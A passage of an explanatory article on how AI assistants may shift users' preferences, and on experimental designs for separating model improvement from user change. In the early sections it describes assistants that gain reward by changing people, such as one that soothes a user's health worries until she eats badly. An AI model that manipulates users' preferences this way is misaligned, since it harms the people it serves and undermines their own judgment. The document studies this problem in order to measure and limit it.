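Learning to write clearer requests is hard to object to, since the editor gets more of what they already wanted and can use the skill elsewhere. If the editor has instead resigned themselves to accepting the assistant's output, the lower correction rate overstates how well they are served, and the remedy is a better assistant or an easier way to correct it.

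Adopting a better standard and drifting without noticing are both preference shaping, but they differ in how the change came about. The editor who now wants sources can point to the readers' questions as a reason, and could have decided against sources on the same evidence. The editor who drifted has only become used to something. Krueger and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say developers shouldn't try to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence.

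Asking people afterward whether they are happy with a change doesn't settle whether the change was good. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is content with the outcome, though it would have horrified her earlier self.

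A better test is whether someone still approves of the change after learning how it happened. Someone could tell the editor that they used to ask for 400 words and that 900 is the model's default. Some editors would return to 400, and others would decide that they like longer reports. This test is also imperfect, because a thoroughly changed person may approve of almost anything that led to their present views. Unnoticed drift in the length of a report is also a much smaller concern than unnoticed drift in someone's health or politics.

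### Eight answers to whose preferences count

If preferences change, a developer has to decide which ones the assistant should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each of which gives a different answer. The table applies them to the editor's two months, starting from the original taste for plain reports. Some notions require comparing outcomes with what would happen if the AI did nothing. The table uses plain drafts for that comparison because they don't change the editor's taste.

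| Notion | Rule | Drafts chosen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Judge each output by the person's preferences at the time. | Formal | Can reward changing people |
| Final reward | Judge everything by their preferences at the end. | Formal | Ignores what they wanted before |
| Initial reward | Judge everything by their preferences at the start. | Plain | Can lock in old preferences |
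| Natural shifts reward | Judge by the preferences they would have developed without the AI. | Plain | Gives up on helping them develop better ones |
| Constrained real-time reward | Use real-time reward, but leave preferences to develop as they would without the AI. | Plain | May permit very little |
| Myopic reward | Consider only the next output. | Plain | Less capable, and still allows clickbait |
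| Privileged reward | Judge by one set of preferences chosen as correct. | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Accept only plans that every possible set of preferences rates at least as highly as inaction, and take one that can't be improved for any of them without making it worse for another. | Plain | Often leaves only inaction |

Minimizing the correction rate over time is closest to optimizing real-time reward, since users judge each output by the standards they hold at the time. Carroll and colleagues put recommender systems in the same category. They think the usual training of LLMs on human ratings is closer to optimizing final reward, because raters judge an output after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

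Five of the eight notions choose plain drafts, but whether that is the right choice depends on what the editor would otherwise come to like. Suppose the choice is instead between reports without sources and reports with them, and all the correction rates stay the same. The editor finds the sources distracting at first and later values them. Those five notions would now prevent a change that most editors would welcome. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples. A different story with identical mathematics can make influence look desirable, so the mathematics alone can't identify the right notion.

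Serving someone's original preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An assistant that serves his original preferences will encourage him to start. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it, but the assistant keeps urging him on.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every notion they examined either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

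### Limits on influence, and the choice of a baseline

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that an AI should pursue people's well-being within five limits, as an alternative to looking for one correct objective.

- **Inner coherence:** the AI should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants and their longer-term goals and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should still approve of what happened when they look back at the end of the period.
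- **Bounded influence:** the AI should not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences should not become less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Bounded influence bears most directly on preference shaping. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance between a person's expected preferences at time *t* with the AI and their expected preferences under a baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that

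Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every time *t*.

Suppose the editor would have kept wanting a formality of 2 without the assistant, but with it wants 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 in four successive months. The distances are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which use 5 units of the budget *B*. The cap δ must be at least 2 to allow this.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to slow down change, but the formula as written limits how far the editor's taste can move from the baseline, not how fast. With a cap of 2, the editor's taste could jump by 2 in the first month. A lasting change also uses up more of the budget every month, even if the assistant has stopped influencing the editor. A developer could fix both problems by limiting how much the distance grows from one month to the next.

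Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. For the editor, the baseline could be writing alone, working with a human assistant, or using last year's version of the software. Each would give a different measure of influence. If the editor's colleagues all use AI, their reports may be getting longer too, and the editor might have come to prefer longer reports even without an assistant. Someone who has never written a report has no settled preference to use as a baseline.

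In the recommender simulation, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. Random recommendations are easy to simulate, but someone who receives drafts in random styles is in a very different position from someone who receives none. Also, the preferences a person would develop without the AI are not always worth protecting. Kanwal and Tran point out that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence.

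### The case for accepting some influence

Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. People form many of their preferences by doing things, and every tool makes some actions easier than others. Every draft has a length and tone, and whatever the assistant chooses becomes an example of what a report can look like. Asking the editor which style they prefer also influences them, because the way a question presents the options affects the answer.

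People use some products because they want to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which would be useless if their users never changed. A writing assistant that helped an editor recognize unclear sentences would probably change what the editor accepts, and the editor might welcome this. Kanwal and Tran therefore want the requirements to depend on how much influence a system has. A tool that someone uses once may need little scrutiny, while an assistant that adapts to one person for years needs much more.

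Some influence is unavoidable, but that is no reason to reward it. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing an incentive to change people's preferences and adding an incentive to keep them fixed. They often favor removing the incentive, because that leaves people free to change their minds. For a writing assistant, this would mean the editor may come to like longer reports, but the developer wouldn't reward the resulting drop in corrections during training or use it to choose between versions. To do this, the developer would need to know how much of the drop came from the change in the editor's preferences.

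## How to test whether the model or the user changed

A log can't show whether the assistant or its users changed, so the developer needs an experiment. The developer could keep the assistant from changing, or return users to an earlier version and see how their correction rate changes.

### A frozen assistant beside an adapting one

The simplest design is a randomized trial. The developer randomly assigns new users to either a frozen assistant or one that personalizes itself to its user. The two assistants start out identical and differ only in whether they adapt. The frozen assistant is the control, like the no-memory assistant in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues.

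Suppose a developer runs such a trial for twelve weeks with these invented results. The base assistant is the one both groups started with.

| Users | Assistant they are using | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| New users | Base | 40% |
| Frozen group, week 12 | Base | 28% |
| Adapting group, week 12 | Adapted | 22% |
| Adapting group, just after week 12 | Base again | 30% |

The frozen assistant was the same in week 12 as in week 1, so the 12-point fall in its group must come from the users, the tasks they brought or the time of year. Giving everyone a few standard tasks at the start and end helps show whether different tasks caused the fall. To check the effect of the time of year, the developer needs similar groups of new users in week 1 and week 12. People who join later often differ from those who joined earlier, as the Bing Copilot data showed. To get similar groups, the developer can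 recruit everyone at the beginning and randomly choose when each person gets access. The example assumes that people who waited until week 12 also corrected 40% of their first drafts.

A trial of an assistant should run on a saved copy of the model, with only the memory or other personal layer free to change. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They warn that many long experiments test a product that its makers keep refining, so the result reflects a series of versions. An algorithm that learns from its users' data changes even if nobody works on it.

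The 6-point gap between the groups in week 12 is the effect of offering an adapting assistant instead of a frozen one. This is the number a developer needs when deciding whether to release a memory feature. But it can't be taken as the assistant's share of the 18-point fall in the adapting group, because the people in the two groups may have changed by different amounts.

### Returning users to the base assistant

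*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang at Google, describes a way to isolate changes in users. The researchers wanted to know whether people had become less inclined to click on search ads ("blindness") or more inclined ("sightedness"). An ordinary A/B test gives one random group the existing system, A, and another group a changed system, B. If B shows more ads, the difference in clicks combines the immediate effect of the extra ads with the effect of any change in users' inclination to click. The immediate effect is often much larger, and it varies with the seasons and with other software updates. The researchers found it practically impossible to correct for that variation with a statistical model.

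They changed the experiment instead. When the test ended, they gave both groups system A for a while, which they call a post-period. Both groups then saw the same thing, so any remaining difference had to come from what they had seen before:

carried-over user change = (result of group B under A) − (result of group A under A).

A pre-period, in which both groups use A before the test begins, checks that the groups were alike to start with.

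In the example, the developer returns a random part of the adapting group to the base assistant after week 12, and these users correct 30% of its drafts. New users correct 40% of drafts from the same assistant, so 10 points of the fall reflect a change in the users. The other 8 points, from 30% to 22%, depended on the adapted assistant.

The frozen group has been using the base assistant all along and corrects 28%. The post-period formula therefore gives 30 − 28 = 2 points. People who had the adapting assistant changed slightly less than people who had the frozen one (10 points against 12), perhaps because they had less to get used to. The gap between the groups combines this difference with the assistant's contribution:

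22 − 28 = (22 − 30) + (30 − 28) = −8 + 2 = −6.

The 12 points are how far people changed with an assistant that never adapted. In the other group the assistant did adapt, so a developer who takes the 6 points as the assistant's share cannot simply attribute the remaining 12 to that group's users.

### What a return to the base assistant can hide

Google's method works well for ads because searchers don't have to give the ads instructions. Users of a personalized assistant do, and they may explain less once it remembers what they want. The editor who used to type "400 words, plain" before every request stops typing it. When the developer removes the memory, the base assistant has neither the stored preference nor the typed instruction, so it writes 900 formal words and the editor corrects it. The reset therefore raises corrections even if the editor wants the same thing and reads just as carefully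 as before.

The net change in the correction rate can hide larger, opposing changes in the user. Suppose the returned users would have corrected only 24% of drafts if they had written requests as full as in their first week. Less checking, higher tolerance and changes in what they wanted would then have lowered the rate by 16 points, while shorter requests would have raised it by 6. The developer would see only a net fall of 10 points, from 40% to 30%.

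One remedy is to tell users that the memory is off and wait until they explain themselves again, but the change the developer wants to measure may fade in the meantime. Results from the first days after any switch are unreliable anyway. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe a test in which Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its MSN home page with a button for its Mail app. Clicks rose by 28%, which looked like a success, but then fell quickly day by day. The researchers believe that people had been clicking because they expected the old button. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying its users.

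Another remedy is to replay old requests. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, used this method to separate a better model from better prompts. They gave 1,893 people a picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it with an image generator, which was either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3. The generators kept no memory between attempts. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the picture. The researchers then ran the prompts of the DALL-E 2 group on DALL-E 3. With *Q* for the similarity to the target picture, the improvement splits into two parts:

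total gain = [*Q*(new model, old prompts) − *Q*(old model, old prompts)] + [*Q*(new model, new prompts) − *Q*(new model, old prompts)].

The model accounted for 51% of the gain and changes in people's prompts for 49%. The researchers fixed the target picture in advance, so nobody could improve their score by changing which picture they wanted.

The developer of a writing assistant can do the same by running each user's requests from week 1 and week 12, on comparable tasks, through the base assistant. If the later requests produce worse drafts, users have come to rely on the memory. Using people's real requests is safer than having another model fill in what they left out. When Jahani and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the prompts, the rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of the newer image generator.

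Returning to the base assistant also fails to detect users who have moved away from it. In the formality example from the theory of performative prediction, the assistant started at 0 and users wanted 2. After several rounds, both were at 4. If the developer now brings back the assistant at 0, it will be 4 points from what users want instead of 2. Users will probably correct it more than they did as newcomers, so by this calculation the adapted assistant will account for more than the entire improvement. The developer could detect the mistake only with a record of what users wanted at the start.

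### Following the change as it happens

A post-period gives no results until the test is over, which can take months. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a second experiment that also uses system B. Google recognized searchers by their cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. In the main experiment, the same cookies get B every day. In the "cookie-day" experiment, Google draws a new random set of cookies each day from a large pool that otherwise gets A. On any given day, both sets see B, but one has seen it for weeks and the other has hardly seen it before. If *T* with a lower index for the starting day and an upper index for the current day stands for a group's average result, the change after *t* days is

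δ(*t*) = *T*₀^*t* − *T*ₜ^*t*.

Researchers call this the cookie-cookie-day comparison. Google used it to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click approached a new level quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly along an exponential curve. The quality of the ads they had seen largely determined whether it rose or fell. The results contributed to Google's decision to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50%. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) argues that the method should also work outside advertising.

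With a frozen assistant, the developer admits some people from the waiting list each week and compares their correction rate with that of people who have had the same assistant from the beginning. In week 12, the difference is 28 − 40 = −12 points.

With an adapting assistant, the same subtraction gives 22 − 40 = −18 points, but this doesn't measure user change because the two groups are no longer getting the same treatment. The long-standing users have an assistant full of notes about them, while the newcomers have an empty one. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) studies how to measure user learning in such cases. The simplest solution is to vary the personalization separately from the user's experience, for example by switching off the assistant's memory of each person on a few random days. This gives results throughout the trial,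 but people don't have time to start explaining themselves again, so the developer also needs the replayed requests.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Google's method requires a special group of users from the outset. Sadeghi and colleagues wanted an estimate that Microsoft could calculate from any ordinary A/B test. They assume that the average result in period *t* is

α + β*ₜ* for the control group, and α + β*ₜ* + τ + δ*ₜ* for the treatment group.

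Here α is a starting level, β*ₜ* is whatever affects everyone in that period, τ is the immediate effect of the treatment, and δ*ₜ* is the change in users since the first period. If *T* and *C* are the averages of the treatment and control groups, then

δ*ₜ* = (*T^t* − *T*¹) − (*C^t* − *C*¹).

The immediate effect is present in both periods, so it cancels out in the first bracket. Subtracting the second bracket removes changes that affected everyone. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences.

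Suppose a developer gives half of its long-standing users a new report format. Over six weeks, the correction rate falls from 35% to 25% with the new format and from 30% to 28% with the old one. The estimate is the difference between the two changes, −10 − (−2) = −8 points. The new format stayed the same throughout, so the 8-point drop comes from a change in the users.

The same formula would mislead in the twelve-week trial. It gives (22 − 40) − (28 − 40) = −6, which is just the gap between the groups again. The treatment did not stay fixed, because the assistant was learning. The control group were newcomers who were also changing, and the formula subtracts their change. The method suits a fixed treatment given to people whose habits have already settled.

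Even then, the method can mistake a seasonal effect for a change in users. If the new format suits end-of-year reports, corrections will fall in December even if no user has changed. Sadeghi and colleagues consider large effects of this kind rare. Their method also assumes that users don't influence each other, which may not hold among colleagues who share drafts and tips.

In return, the method needs fewer people. Sadeghi and colleagues compare it with a version of Google's design in which a new group switches to the treatment in each period. If *n* users vary with variance σ², *k* is the number of groups and ρ is the correlation between one user's results in different periods, the variances of the two estimates are

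2*k*σ²/*n* for the staggered groups, and 8(1 − ρ)σ²/*n* for the difference-in-differences.

A trial with twelve weekly periods needs 13 groups. If ρ is 0.5, the staggered design has a variance of 26σ²/*n*, compared with 4σ²/*n* for the other design, so it needs 6.5 times as many users for the same precision.

### Combining groups and counting the people who leave

Most products gain users every day, and neither method makes full use of them. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, combine all the available comparisons. To find the effect of three days' experience, for instance, they compare people who joined on day 0 with people joining on day 3, people who joined on day 1 with people joining on day 4, and so on. For users who joined on day *k* and have *t* days' experience, the estimate is

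δ*ₖ*(*t*) = *Tₖ*^(*t*+*k*) − *T*₍*ₜ*₊*ₖ*₎^(*t*+*k*).

They then average the estimates, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance, so more precise estimates count more. Suppose one comparison gives −10 points with a standard error of 2, and an independent one gives −13 with a standard error of 4. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is −10.6 with a standard error of about 1.8.

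Simionato and colleagues tested this on 14 days of click records from 41,768 users, with artificial effects added. Over 100 simulations, the average 95% confidence interval was 0.38 wide, compared with 0.76 for the cookie-cookie-day comparison and 1.08 for the difference-in-differences. Sadeghi and colleagues found the opposite order for the last two. The results probably differ because people joined throughout Simionato and colleagues' test, so the difference-in-differences could use only the first day's arrivals. It also combines four noisy averages, while the cookie-cookie-day comparison combines two.

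The calculation can be adapted to an assistant in the same way as Google's, with the same condition that the assistant be frozen. Its more important lesson for developers concerns people who leave. Simionato and colleagues estimate how a treatment changes both the average result *f* among active users and the share *S* of users who are still active. The total effect on value is

Σ [*f_T*(*t*)*S_T*(*t*) − *f_C*(*t*)*S_C*(*t*)],

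summed over time, with *T* for treatment and *C* for control. They illustrate it with a simulated streaming service that inserts ads between programs. Clicks per active user rose by 0.32 in the first week, and the long-term effect was close to zero (0.02). But the ads also drove people away, so the total effect was −0.70.

For an assistant, *f* should be the number of uncorrected drafts. If it were the number of corrections, every departure would look like a success, because people who have left make none. Suppose each active user in the twelve-week trial requests ten drafts a week, and 90% of the frozen group but only 70% of the adapting group are still active at the end. The frozen assistant then produces 0.9 × 10 × 0.72 ≈ 6.5 uncorrected drafts a week per person who started. The adapting assistant produces 0.7 × 10 × 0.78 ≈ 5.5, despite its lower correction rate.

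Departures can also explain part of the 10-point drop that seemed to stay with the users. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, list survivorship bias among the problems that can distort long tests more than any real effect. Only people who stayed for twelve weeks can be switched back to the base assistant. If they corrected only 36% of drafts when they were new, their own behavior changed by 6 points, and the other 4 points reflect who left. The developer should therefore compare their correction rate with the rate from their own first weeks, as well as with that of newcomers.

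### Separating targets, tolerance and checking

The 10 points that stayed with the users could mean that those users want something different, put up with more, or read less carefully. Four more tests can help the developer tell these apart, and can be run on a small random sample at the start and in week 12. People on the waiting list should take them too, since a new manager or a general fashion for longer reports could change anyone.

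For some tasks, the developer can ask users to write down what they want before they see a draft, including the length, the tone and what the report must contain. That draft can't influence the note, though months of earlier drafts may have. If the editor writes "400 words" in week 1 and again later, the length they want probably hasn't changed. The developer can also score the assistant's latest drafts against the notes from week 1, which would reveal the shift from 2 to 4 in the formality example. The assistant should not see the notes, because they would act as clearer requests. Writing them may also make users hold on to their original wishes, so there is reason to ask only a sample of users.

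The developer can also ask people to write a short report without the assistant. If the editor's own reports have grown from 400 words to 700, the editor has picked up some of the assistant's style as a habit. This is weaker evidence about targets, since people don't always write the way they want an assistant to write.

To test whether users still check the assistant's work, the developer can insert mistakes that any user would want to fix, such as a wrong total, and count how many users catch. Anthropic ran a test of this type when it placed a dangerous command among the permission prompts. The sample should also include good drafts, because a user can become more accepting in general without becoming worse at spotting errors. In the final task of the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people who had used the memory-based assistant accepted about half a suggestion more on average than the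 no-memory group, but only among plausible suggestions. A test with only impossible suggestions would not have shown this difference, and someone who only counted acceptances could have mistaken it for carelessness.

Finally, the developer asks the user to choose between two finished versions of the same report, one in the model's default style and one in the style the user wrote in before they had the assistant. The versions contain the same facts and appear unlabeled in random order. Picking either one takes the same effort, so the choice reflects the user's taste rather than resignation to the default.

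The table shows what each change in the editor would do to the results by week 12, if it were the only change.

| Change in the editor | Target written in advance | Report written alone | Planted errors caught | Blind choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved target | Longer | Probably longer | As many | Model default |
| Higher tolerance | Same | Same | As many | Earlier style |
| Less checking | Same | Same | Fewer | Earlier style |
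| Clearer requests | Same | Same | As many | Earlier style |

Higher tolerance and clearer requests produce the same pattern, but replaying old and new requests distinguishes them. The developer can also measure tolerance directly by giving people drafts that miss their written length target by known amounts, such as 50, 150 and 300 words, and asking them to point out every difference they notice. If they point out the differences as reliably as before but fix fewer of them, they have become more tolerant or find fixing them less worthwhile.

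These results can be used to roughly divide the 10-point fall among its causes. Suppose users caught 80% of planted errors at the start and 68% at the end, which is 0.85 times as many. If their attention to real shortcomings fell in the same proportion, less checking alone would have reduced corrections from 40% to 34%. That accounts for 6 points and leaves 4 for tolerance, targets and requests together. The assumption of equal proportions is a strong one, because people may still spot a wrong total after they have stopped noticing an overly formal sentence.

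### Time, numbers and what to report

Changes in users take time to appear. According to internal slides by Google (2023), which became an exhibit in a US court case, ads blindness takes weeks to develop. After one drastic cut in the number of ads, revenue took several months to recover. Hohnhold and colleagues usually ran their treatments for about three months, while Sigerson and colleagues report that treatments in the industry typically run for three days to three months.

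Short tests often lead to the right decision. According to Sigerson and colleagues, an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix found that the choice after two weeks would have matched the choice after two months in 95% of cases. The exceptions include changes to content quality, which are the closest comparison to an assistant whose drafts slowly change what people accept. When Facebook removed some quality rules from its post ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Effects can also keep growing in the same direction. In an experiment with audio ads on the music service Pandora, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. A twelve-week trial is therefore reasonable, but it may understate the eventual change.

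The number of people needed depends mainly on the size of the difference. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. If correction rates vary between users with a standard deviation of 20 points, that effect equals the 6-point gap in the example. Detecting the 2-point difference between the groups on the base assistant would take about nine times as many people, or some 3,400 per group. At the rates Akbulut and colleagues paid, participant payments for the initial survey and five days of sessions came to roughly $60,000. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, describe other practical difficulties, such as keeping participants, fixing bugs during the study and not burdening people with too many questions.

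A developer who wants to claim that corrections fell because the assistant improved should report at least the following beside the correction rate.

| Measure | How to get it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate of experienced users on the base assistant | Return a small random sample to it, and replay their old requests | Worse drafts for those users |
| Correction rate of new users on the same assistant in the same week | Random start dates | Some people have to wait |
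| Share of planted errors caught | A few altered drafts per person | Users' time, and the risk that an error escapes |
| Share of blind choices for the earlier style | Two short sessions, months apart | Storage of old writing samples |
| Share of starting users still active, with uncorrected drafts per starting user | Existing logs | Very little |

A developer who plants errors in real work should warn participants that some drafts contain deliberate mistakes, even though the warning will make them more alert. The developer should also correct every planted mistake before the document goes to anyone else. Using practice documents instead is safer still.

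Loss of privacy is the hardest drawback to reduce, because several of these tests depend on keeping what people wrote and wanted before the assistant could influence them. For many purposes, the developer can store measurements such as length and formality and delete the text, but blind choices require at least a sample of the user's earlier style. Users should be able to withdraw that sample, as participants in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues could withdraw their data. Consent to the experiment itself also matters. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* describes widespread ethical and legal criticism of experiments that platforms run on their users, much of it prompted by a Facebook study that manipulated people's news feeds to see whether their moods would change. A developer can ask for volunteers instead, but they may be more attentive than its ordinary users.
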